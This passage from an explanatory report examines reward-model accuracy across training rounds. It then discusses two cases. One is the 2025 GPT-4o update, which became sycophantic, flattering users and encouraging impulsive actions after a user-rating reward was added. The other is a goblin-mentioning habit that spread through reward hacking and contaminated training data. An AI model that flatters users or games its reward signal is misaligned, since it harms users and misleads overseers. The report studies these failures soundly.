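| One batch, after adding it to the training data | 74.2% | 66.9% |

On later interactive chats, the reward models were barely more accurate than random guessing, which would score 50%. Adding a new batch to the training data sharply raised accuracy on that batch, with almost no loss of accuracy on older ones. This agrees with the simulations, in which pooling old and new comparisons worked best.

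The low figures don't prove that optimization caused the errors. Later batches may cover different topics, involve different annotators or contain pairs that are harder to tell apart, and disagreement among people limits the accuracy that any reward model can reach. The high figures describe a batch after the reward model has learned from it, but the next policy's responses will belong to the next batch. The first row of the table is therefore more relevant to a developer about to start another round of optimization.

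The accuracy figures don't show whether the reward models were confident when they were wrong. A developer who already collects such batches could check this with little extra work by recording the old reward model's predicted probabilities and uncertainty on each new batch before training on it. Doing this over several rounds would measure calibration against real human judgments of the current policy's responses, which most of the simulations lack.

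### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

Unlike a gold model in a simulation, people can give systematically wrong feedback. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) point out in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* that collecting new labels and retraining can amplify this bias when the policy also determines which responses people compare.

A prominent example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28 because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened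 the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A moderate change in weighting can have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 1 point higher on user feedback. If the primary signal has 60% of the weight, the flattering answer's total is 0.2 lower, and optimization at β = 0.1 divides its odds by about 7. If the primary signal has 40%, the total is 0.2 higher, and optimization multiplies the odds by about 7. The signals are the same in both cases, and each may predict its own kind of feedback accurately.

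OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, whether users liked the answers, so it was likely to miss the same problem, just as an ensemble misses an error that all its members share. The most independent check came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the positive results.

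An epistemic uncertainty estimate would probably not have caught this failure, because with millions of ratings a reward model could learn precisely which answers get a thumbs-up without learning whether they helped users. OpenAI similarly said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. More short-term ratings would not have captured those changes.

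OpenAI's account is limited as evidence because it gives no accuracy or calibration figures for any reward model, no weights for the different signals, and no experiment that removes one change at a time. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and suspects that several changes contributed, including some that had looked beneficial on their own. As in the simulations, optimization raised a measured score while quality fell. But the simulations correct such errors with new labels from a reliable judge, whereas at OpenAI people had to notice that the feedback was misleading and stop using it that way. OpenAI has since said that it will treat such behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

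### A habit that outlived its reward

A less harmful case shows how an error can persist from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

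To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the two words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with the words higher, which nobody had intended. The signal applied only to training with the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI also found many outputs with the words in the examples it used for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate written responses. It attributes the spread to rewarded outputs entering the training data, which made later models more likely to produce the same words.

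No single comparison would have revealed the problem, because one goblin in an answer can be charming. The same was true of the stories that nearly all opened with the same line. Someone also had to suspect those words before making the comparison that identified the reward signal. A later search found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had spread too.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

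This complicates the advice to restart each round from the reference policy. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the reference policy had never trained on an optimized policy's outputs, so restarting removed any exploits the last policy had learned. If developers train the next reference policy partly on such outputs, it starts with those exploits. A KL penalty then doesn't discourage them, because it measures distance from a model that already has them.
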